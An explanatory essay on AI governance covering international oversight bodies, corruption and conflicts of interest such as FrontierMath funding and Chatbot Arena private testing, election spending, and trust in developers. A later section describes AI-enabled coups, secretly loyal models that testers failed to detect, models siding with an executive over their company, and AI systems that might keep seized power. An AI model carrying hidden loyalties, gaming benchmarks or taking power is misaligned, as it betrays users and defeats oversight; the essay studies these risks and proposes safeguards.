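Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two other panel members were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. Agreement between the two reports would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups.

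### A joint laboratory or an inspection agency

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pools money from about two dozen countries to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to develop advanced models the same way. Scientists would have less reason to rush because they would work for one laboratory instead of competing companies. A council of member states would set the budget and appoint the director.

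An international AI laboratory would have very different costs from CERN's. CERN's members contribute roughly $1.5 billion a year, while Anthropic alone has promised three cloud companies at least $276 billion over the life of its contracts. CERN also publishes its results, but a laboratory that trained dangerous models would have to keep their weights secret, so outside scientists could check much less. The UN panel recognises that countries may need to pool computing power, data and talent, but proposes a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund in response, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*.

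The other common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. If its board of 35 states finds a breach, the board reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested a similar agency for superintelligence. It would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. Such an agency could do the checking that a conditional promise to pause requires.

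*Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reports that 20 countries and the European Union asked the UN in September 2026 for a watchdog that could verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China joined them, and OpenAI was promoting an American-led alternative. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quotes estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. If both countries stayed out, the watchdog's inspectors would have access to at most about a tenth of that computing power.

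### Why courts can't easily correct these bodies

International organisations usually have legal immunity, which means that national courts can't hear cases against them without their consent. Immunity is useful because it stops courts from interfering with an organisation's work. If an AI inspectorate without immunity reported that a company had secretly trained a forbidden model, a court in the company's home country could freeze the inspectorate's bank account or make it hand over the names of its informants.

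But immunity also protects an organisation that has done serious harm. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued the UN in New York, and in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld its immunity. The treaty that grants this immunity requires the UN to offer another way of settling private claims, but the UN had refused to consider the victims' claims.

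Some international bodies have narrower immunity. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that the World Bank's private lending arm could be sued in the United States over commercial activities, just as foreign governments can. The Indian fishermen and farmers who had sued over a power plant still lost, because lower courts found that their complaint was too weakly connected to the United States.

The UN panel's members have narrower protection. They are "experts on mission", a status that covers what they write and do in that role, so a developer couldn't sue them for criticising its models. The Secretary-General can waive the protection, and should if keeping it would obstruct justice.

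Because courts play little role, an organisation has to catch its own mistakes. Member states sit on a governing board that controls the budget and can replace the head. Conflict-of-interest rules bar people from decisions in which they have a private stake. Inspectors investigate waste and misconduct, and an ethics office advises staff and protects those who report problems. The UN has both, as well as a Joint Inspection Unit, which UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* describes as an independent external oversight body. An organisation can also invite outsiders to review it, as the World Bank and the climate panel each did after a scandal.

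### The World Bank's altered rankings

From 2003 the World Bank, which lends to governments, ranked countries by how easy their laws made it to run a business. Governments advertised improvements in their *Doing Business* rank and sometimes changed laws to raise it.

In June 2020 staff internally reported irregularities in the data. The bank suspended the series that August and then hired WilmerHale, the law firm that would investigate Altman's dismissal three years later. The firm reported in September 2021 that China would have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, but staff changed its data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and it ranked 78th, the same as the year before. The firm also found improper changes affecting Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

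When the first changes were made, the bank was seeking more capital from its member states and expected China to play a key part. WilmerHale reported that senior officials, including Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, had pressed staff to improve China's position. She denied acting improperly. By 2021 she was running the International Monetary Fund, whose board questioned both her and the investigators. The board found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role, and it kept her in the job. Her responsibility is still disputed, although it is well established that the data were altered.

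The World Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day it published the findings. A separate panel of economists had recommended that the bank stop selling governments advice on how to improve their scores. The replacement report, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 and has no single overall ranking.

The bank had a board, internal auditors and an ethics office throughout, but they did not prevent the changes. The internal reports came more than two and a half years after the 2018 edition, partly because staff feared reprisals. The outside investigation by WilmerHale did much more, and the bank published the firm's report.

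### The climate panel's conflict-of-interest policy

The 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) wrongly warned that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Some reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but its writers did not follow up properly. When the mistake became public in early 2010, critics also asked whether the chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had a conflict of interest because he advised companies. A review by the accountants KPMG found that the companies' fees had gone to his research institute, not to him.

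Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. In its August 2010 report, the council judged the assessment process successful overall but found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors. It recommended creating an executive committee, strengthening checks on how authors answer reviewers, and limiting the chair to one term.

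Governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011 and procedures for applying it that November, and they created the executive committee. The term limit applied only to future chairs, so Pachauri stayed until 2015. He resigned that year after an employee of his institute accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. The review led to better rules within about 15 months but did not settle how to remove a chair whom people no longer trusted.

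### How well protected are the AI bodies?

The World Bank depended on money from the countries it ranked. The UN panel is better placed in one respect, because it doesn't rank anyone and its findings don't need UN approval. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a similar step for AI, in which an advisory council could amend reports by a two-thirds vote to win political support. Without such a council, governments have fewer chances to soften findings, but they may also be more willing to ignore them.

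States still influence who writes the reports. The Secretary-General chose 40 names from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to Desmarais (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, a country could not reject individual nominees. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained. Its representative alleged that the Russian nominee managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest, according to the United Nations' account of the debate.

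Members are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, although the panel held more than 60 online meetings in about its first three months. That favours people whose employers will give them the time. Oweke reports that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. These four may know more than the other 36 about how frontier models work, so they could have a disproportionate influence on a draft.

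The panel's named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the report gives no amounts or conditions for their contributions. The founding resolution asks for contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", which a list of names only partly achieves.

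UN panel members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. They compare the panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. The UN panel could copy the European agency quite cheaply. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and published forms would help readers judge such reports. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, and the September brief was hardly favorable to OpenAI. But outsiders can't tell which members have ties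 or whether those members stepped aside.

Disclosure to one institution may not be enough when the same expert advises several. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, notes that Britain planned to award Mila, the institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition for work on the safety report he chaired. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British research programme that gave LawZero, another nonprofit he founded, up to £697,756. The government says the board has no role in choosing grants. Kahl presents these cases as questions for institutions, not accusations against Bengio. Each decision may have been proper, but the government has not published its conflict assessment for the Mila contract or explained how the programme's advisers declared their interests.

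All three bodies also depend on evidence from the companies. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. The panel may have little choice, since its mandate covers only existing research. It could still mark which findings rely on a company's own claims, as the assurance levels proposed for audits would. The safety report's reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can correct technical errors. Publishing their comments and the writers' replies would show whether they also argued for milder conclusions.

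The founding resolution has no procedure for removing a member or co-chair of the UN panel before the three-year term ends. The members elect the co-chairs and could perhaps replace them under rules of their own. Otherwise, the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference in its 2027 review. The British government could decline to reappoint the chair of the safety report, which is simpler but gives one government a lot of influence.

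A weak procedure for removing the head of an international body is tolerable if the body only writes reports, because readers can ignore a bad report. It would be dangerous at a joint laboratory with a very capable model. CERN's council can dismiss its director-general by a two-thirds majority of member states, and a similar rule would be a reasonable starting point for such a laboratory. But states can abuse this power. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, and member states voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get the job back. An AI inspectorate would need stated grounds for dismissal and a tribunal that could rule before a successor took over.

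### The case for national control

The alternative is for each country to supervise its own developers. The Inquirer reports that an American representative told the General Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", because authoritarian governments might influence them. The World Bank case partly supports this worry. National agencies can also fine companies, search offices and keep military secrets, which are powers that no international body is likely to get soon. Courts can overrule national agencies that break the law.

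National governments can also use their power arbitrarily. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise this as executive discretion without a statutory process. Governments also want their own companies to win and, like those companies, may ignore a danger in order to win. People in countries without a frontier developer could be harmed by AI but would have no vote on the rules.

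Even a country with good experts may need another government's permission to test foreign AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new American models, but the US government had asked developers not to share them with the institute. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that the United States dropped that request in October 2026.

Governments can also negotiate without creating an organisation. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September. The two countries account for about 90% of the leading computing power, so they could restrain most frontier development if they agreed, and could do so faster than the UN's 193 members. They would still need a way to check each other's compliance, and the other 191 countries would have to accept whatever they decided.

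## Corruption and conflicts of interest

Boards, auditors and international bodies all depend on people who hold power on behalf of others. Corruption is the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. An employee who copies a model's weights for a competitor in return for a job is corrupt, but a burglar who steals them is not, because nobody entrusted him with them. The gain doesn't have to be money, and the abuse doesn't have to be a crime. A manager who gives a contract to her brother's company may not be breaking any law, but she is using her employer's power to benefit her family.

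### What counts as corruption

Suppose an employee of a frontier developer decides whether its models have passed their safety tests.

| Term | What it would mean in her case |
| --- | --- |
| Conflict of interest | She owns shares that will rise if the model passes |
| Error | She misreads the results and passes a model that failed |
| Corruption | She knows that the model failed but passes it to protect her shares |
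| Institutional corruption | The developer legally funds most of the researchers who could check her work, and they gradually stop asking awkward questions |
| Capture | A regulator makes the developer's own test the legal standard, and new competitors can't afford to run it |

A person with a conflict of interest has it before making any decision, and may still decide honestly. But outsiders usually can't tell why someone made a decision, so organisations have rules about conflicts instead of waiting for proof of bad motives.

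The political theorist Dennis Thompson developed the idea of institutional corruption in *Ethics in Congress* (1995). In the cases that concerned him, the gain is political rather than personal, and it may even help the institution do its work. In 1987, five US senators met banking regulators who were investigating a bank owned by Charles Keating, a major fundraiser for their campaigns and causes. Senators need to raise campaign money and often help constituents deal with officials, so neither activity is improper in itself. Thompson was concerned about the connection between them, which bypassed the normal ways of deciding whether a banker deserves help. The World Bank's altered rankings are somewhat similar, since the World Bank needed capital from its members and the apparent benefit went to the institution.

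The law scholar Lawrence Lessig uses the term more broadly, to mean a systematic influence, often legal, that draws an institution away from its purpose or weakens the public's reasons for trusting it. His version covers far more cases than Thompson's and is harder to disprove, because he looks for unhealthy dependence rather than a particular improper exchange.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it mainly serves their interests, a pattern known as regulatory capture. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new major airline since it was created in 1938. Capture doesn't require bribes, because officials who get most of their information from an industry may come to see its problems as their own. Companies can also capture private auditors, as factories in Gujarat did when they chose and paid their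 own.

### A test in four questions

Four questions help to separate these ideas in a real case:

1. What power did the person or organisation hold?
2. Who entrusted them with it?
3. What did they, or someone close to them, gain?
4. What duty did they breach?

If there was no gain, the case is probably an error or negligence. If there was a gain but no breach of duty, it may be only a conflict of interest. In the table, "proved" means a court has found the facts, and "admitted" means the people responsible have acknowledged them. "Alleged" means the accusation is untested, and "disputed" means the parties disagree about what happened or whether it was wrong.

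| Case | Power, and who entrusted it | Gain | Duty | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath test | Contributors and readers relied on Epoch AI to run a neutral test | Funding for Epoch; access to the problems for OpenAI | To disclose who paid and who could see the answers | Poor disclosure admitted; misuse of the answers not shown |
| Private testing on Chatbot Arena | The public relied on its operators to rank models | Better scores for some developers | To rank models on equal terms | Private testing admitted; unfairness disputed |
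| Sam Altman's outside investments | OpenAI's board entrusted him with running the company | A possible rise in the value of his holdings | Loyalty to OpenAI | Some holdings admitted; no breach proved |
| Recording device at OpenAI | OpenAI gave an engineer access to its offices | None that prosecutors have identified | Confidentiality | Alleged; he pleaded not guilty |
| Theft of Google's AI secrets | Google gave an engineer access to confidential files | Technology for his own start-up | Confidentiality | Proved at trial |

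### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, announced it in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its sponsor. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems reportedly still didn't know OpenAI was involved. A post on LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that most of the mathematicians had expected the questions and answers to stay private and only Epoch to run the test.

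Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role publicly, and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. But the agreement did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have communicated with them more systematically and openly.

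Epoch failed to disclose a conflict of interest. No public evidence shows that anyone at Epoch took money personally or altered a score, so the case doesn't meet the definition of corruption. It is closer to what Lessig calls institutional corruption, because the arrangement was legal and gave readers less reason to trust the test.

The more serious suspicion is that OpenAI used the answers to improve its score. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%. Epoch pointed out that it had used a newer set of problems and that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time, so the low score doesn't establish that OpenAI trained on the answers.

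The 50 withheld solutions make cheating easier to detect, though only if it has a large effect. Suppose a model solves 25% of the other problems. If it is equally good at the withheld ones, chance alone gives its score on them a standard error of:

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 6 percentage points

Any score from about 13% to 37% would then be unsurprising. If a model had memorised most of the answers, a much lower score on the withheld set would reveal it, but a five-point gain from seeing the answers would be too small to detect.

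Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part. Its *Our Funding* page now lists every donation of at least $70,000, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Readers can take that conflict of interest into account when Epoch compares Anthropic's models with OpenAI's, though publishing the list doesn't remove it.

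### Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking the public to vote. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the more helpful one. The votes produce a score like a chess player's rating. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, the chance that a user prefers it is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

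A lead of 100 points means that users should prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the operators of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions on the real leaderboard and found that submitting more than one could give a developer an advantage even if the versions were identical.

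The size of that advantage depends on how much the versions differ. After 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points from chance. The highest-scoring of ten identical models will on average land about 1.5 standard errors, or roughly 10 points, above its true score. That can raise a model several places when the leading scores are close. A gain of 100 points requires versions that really differ, and part of that gain comes from choosing one that users do prefer.

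The operators replied that they had described pre-release testing publicly since March 2024, and that any developer could submit more versions. They said it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. They also denied that a developer is treated unfairly just because a competitor chooses to run more tests.

The reply is reasonable for lucky scores, because new votes after release should gradually correct them. It is weaker if the version on the leaderboard is not the one people can use. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place. When the version Meta had released was ranked later, it placed about 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they expected, and they tightened it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the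 Llama 4 team had "fudged" its benchmark results a little by using different models for different tests.

Both sides of the dispute had commercial interests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators set up a company in 2025 and took money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in OpenAI. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, and anyone can check the statistics. But the company that runs the leaderboard now has a commercial reason to keep large developers happy.

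### Outside holdings

Altman has invested in many companies, and some of them do business with OpenAI. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to use content from Reddit, in which he was a large shareholder. Reddit's share price jumped on the news. The announcement disclosed his stake and said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal. He had a conflict of interest, but if the announcement is accurate, he didn't use OpenAI's power to enrich himself.

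An earlier case is less clear. *Wired* reported in 2023 that in 2019 OpenAI had signed a non-binding letter about buying $51 million of chips from Rain, a start-up in which Altman had personally invested more than $1 million. The public record doesn't show how far Altman stayed out of the decision.

Helen Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Even if he gained nothing personally, the directors needed to know about his ownership to judge it for themselves.

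A company can manage a conflict of interest by making the person sell the investment, keeping them out of the decision or disclosing the conflict. Disclosure is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A director with a stake in a supplier should therefore declare the stake and also leave the room before the vote. Keeping conflicted directors out of a decision is harder at OpenAI if the conflict is between the company and its foundation, because most of the foundation's directors sit on both boards.

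### The arrest at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They allege that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no permission to enter (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September. Prosecutors say security cameras filmed him entering the room and later checking behind the television.

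Prosecutors also say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that he was days from leaving for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, intended to spend his paternity leave there, and planned to return. Forlini (2026) reported that one of them called the allegations "wholly out of character". Prosecutors also pointed out that a Saudi military official had booked a flight out for the defendant's wife and son. According to 凤凰网, the defence replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law.

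He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the single charge, which carries up to five years in prison. A conviction would not by itself prove corruption, because the charge concerns the recording, not the reason for it. Prosecutors have not said what he meant to do with the recordings, so the third of the four questions has no answer yet.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He stole thousands of pages of confidential material on AI technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he took it to build a start-up in China. The prosecutors therefore showed a private gain as well as a breach of Google's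 trust.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence the people who write the rules. In the United States, much of this money goes through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of it came from two opposing networks.

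| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

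Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. He finished second in the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from official records that the two networks spent a total of $50.7 million on primaries. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

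Leading the Future began with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the November vote. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections, though the gift could free other donors' money for campaigns. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network didn't answer Sledge's request for comment, and no regulator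 is known to have ruled on the complaint.

### Institutional corruption or lawful advocacy?

Lessig's argument applies to this spending. Voters entrust lawmakers with the power to make rules, and expect them to judge an AI bill on its merits. A lawmaker who depends on wealthy donors, or fears them, also has to consider how a vote will affect the next election, even if nobody offers a bribe. If a network spends $8 million against one lawmaker who wrote an AI law, 20 others may drop their own bills, and the spending records will cover only the one race. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), one purpose of the money is to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules.

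The companies can easily afford the whole $79 million, which is less than 0.1% of what investors paid for Anthropic's shares in November. That sum is enormous for the candidates, and people who worry about AI but aren't rich can't match it.

Defenders reply that spending money to argue for a policy is ordinary democratic activity, which the US Constitution protects. AI companies know a lot about the technology, and a badly written law could do harm. The industry's donors disagree with one another, so voters heard both sides, and voters made the final decision. A lawmaker may also oppose state AI laws because she thinks they are a mistake, in which case her supporters donate because of her opinion and their donations didn't cause it.

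This reply is strong against a charge of corruption in the strict sense, because no public evidence shows that a lawmaker traded a vote for support. It is less convincing against Lessig's charge. A disagreement between two groups of AI investors and executives doesn't give the public a voice, and voters can't properly discount an advertisement if they can't find out who paid for it. The 2026 results also show only that the money failed to elect many candidates, not whether it frightened lawmakers who weren't on the ballot.

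The objection still applies to Public First, even though it favours stricter rules. Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a small competitor can't, so rules that are good for the public could also protect its position. Stigler's theory predicts that a company will support regulation of this kind. Whether the rules are designed to benefit the public or to protect Anthropic should be judged by their content, such as whether they exempt small developers, and not by which company paid for the campaign.

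### Moving between companies and government

A company can also gain influence by hiring officials or by sending its own people into government. An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. A former official may know which arguments will persuade old colleagues, who may also take a friend's calls more readily than a stranger's.

As prime minister, Rishi Sunak set up Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In October 2025 he became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee that reviewed such appointments saw a risk that he could give the companies unfair access and influence, and told him not to lobby the government for them for two years after leaving office. He said he would give his pay to charity. Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025 after leading the American AI Safety Institute, which had tested one of the company's models.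 Neither move is evidence that the official did Anthropic a favour while in office.

People also move from industry into government. The venture capitalist David Sacks became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 while remaining a partner at his investment firm. The White House gave him ethics waivers and he sold many holdings, but in November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that he still had 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied that he was profiting from the job, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules. His power and financial interests are clear, but whether he breached a duty is disputed.

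Banning all moves between government and AI companies would make it harder for governments to hire experts, because few people understand frontier models and governments can't match the companies' pay. The usual compromise is a waiting period. US law also permanently bars former officials from representing an outside party to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they handled personally. But this ban doesn't stop a former official from advising the company behind the scenes, or address decisions the official made years earlier in the hope of a job.

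### Insiders who make a system serve them

AI may create a form of corruption with no close equivalent in other industries. Someone who helps train a model could secretly make it serve them instead of its users or the company. If that model later did much of a government's or an army's work, the insider could have more power than anyone could get through bribery.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the worst case, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. This is a forecast, and nobody has reported such a coup or caught an insider at a frontier developer who had trained a hidden loyalty into a model in public use. The paper's argument depends on three premises.

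**Replaceable staff.** People who seize power today need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and many would refuse. Davidson argues in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently capable AI systems could replace these staff and would follow orders more readily. He doesn't think the plotters would need to control every system. In his example, 10% of military systems might be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

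Davidson accepts that established democracies have been very resistant to military coups, but is more worried about elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power step by step, as happened in Venezuela. Automation could help such leaders long before it was complete. This is a reply to the objection that armies and ministries adopt technology slowly, and that people would notice if these institutions handed all their power to machines.

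*Loyalty Capture* (2026) offers some evidence about whom AI staff would obey. It ran 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models recommended investments for a fictional company. The projects cost money at first and paid off later, so a chief executive who cared about this year's results might prefer to reject a good one. The models favoured the chief executive's personal incentives, even at the company's expense. Nobody had trained them to be disloyal, and the paper attributes their behaviour to their position as the executive's subordinates. Advising on a fictional investment is very different from helping with a coup, but the finding counts against the hope that AI staff would stand up to a selfish boss by default.

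**Hidden loyalties.** *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular party's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. Researchers have already trained simple secret loyalties into models with downloadable weights, and testers who could only question the models failed to detect the loyalties. The paper also cites a deployed model that looked up one person's views before answering some political questions. This description matches xAI's Grok 4, which users caught searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with its maker, and the company changed the model's instructions. By xAI's account, nobody had planted a loyalty. The behavior was also not well hidden, because users could see the searches.

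*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on LessWrong, finds little evidence so far for the objection that a model's secret loyalty is unlikely to be both powerful and well hidden. Sceptics reason that training often has unintended side effects, so a model meant to help one person might start to misbehave in obvious ways. The post does argue, however, that defenders have a better chance against hidden loyalties than against models that develop bad goals by accident. Someone has to plant a loyalty, and only a limited number of people have both the access and the motive, so investigators can test a model for favouritism towards each of them. They can also check its work with models from other developers, which probably won't share its loyalty.

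**Exclusive access.** A small group gains most if its AI is much stronger than anyone else's. As long as several developers are within a few months of one another, a government, a court or a rival company can use similar systems to expose or resist a plot. This is the strongest objection to the forecast in its present form. The objection would weaken if AI began to automate its own development and one company pulled far ahead, which is more likely than not according to the LessWrong post. If a company keeps its best model for internal use, outsiders may not know how large its lead is.

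A reader's comment on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to let AI systems seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would make the attempt more dangerous for everybody.

The proposed safeguards correspond to the three premises. Governments can keep people in roles where refusing an order matters, and can require military AI to obey the law and not just whoever commands it. Developers can publish whom their models are supposed to serve, require several people to approve changes to training, keep records that no single executive can alter, and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. They can also give courts, legislatures and independent evaluators access to their strongest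 models, so that no small group has them to itself.

Each safeguard has a drawback. Wider access creates more opportunities for theft, and extra approvals slow down research. A model that obeys the law also needs a way to determine what the law requires when a president and a court disagree, which is when the safeguard would matter most. The controls on training are probably the best place to start, because they would also catch ordinary sabotage and theft. But they have to apply to the chief executive as well, and nobody inside a company has the power to insist on that if its founder can replace the board.

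## When trust in a developer fails

A developer can lose people's trust even if nobody there is corrupt. Its managers may drop a promise that has become expensive, or keep one but be unable to prove it. For example, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman for not being candid with them, but did not accuse him of private gain.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by what happens when each fails. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them. People who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill, so they can be betrayed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not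 trust them. A developer that asks the public for trust is therefore asking for something different from one that opens its records to auditors.

The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that I trust you if I believe you have a reason to take my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. A bank that renews its contract with Anthropic every year has some grounds for this kind of trust. Someone who might die in an attack planned with an AI model has much weaker grounds, because they have no such relationship with the developer.

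According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustworthy party must be both competent and willing to do what it is trusted to do. OpenAI's staff did not want their models to break into Hugging Face, but they failed to prevent it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't, and that societies should not simply aim for more trust. To judge who is trustworthy, people need evidence of competence, honesty and reliability.

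Trust can fail when people rely on a developer that doesn't deserve it or refuse to rely on one that does. The second failure gets less attention. When AI executives warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what they had to gain. The question is fair, but if the executives were right and lawmakers dismissed them as self-interested, the public would lose a useful warning.

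### When relying on someone is worth the risk

The sociologist James Coleman treated the decision to trust as a bet. Let *G* be what you gain if the other party keeps faith, *L* what you lose if it doesn't, and *p* the probability that it does. If refusing leaves you with 0, relying is worthwhile on average when:

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0

Rearranging gives the lowest acceptable probability:

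*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 1 and *L* is 9, relying on the other party is worthwhile only if *p* is above 90%. If *p* is 85%, you would lose 0.5 on average (0.85 − 0.15 × 9). Raising *L* to 999 raises the threshold to 99.9%.

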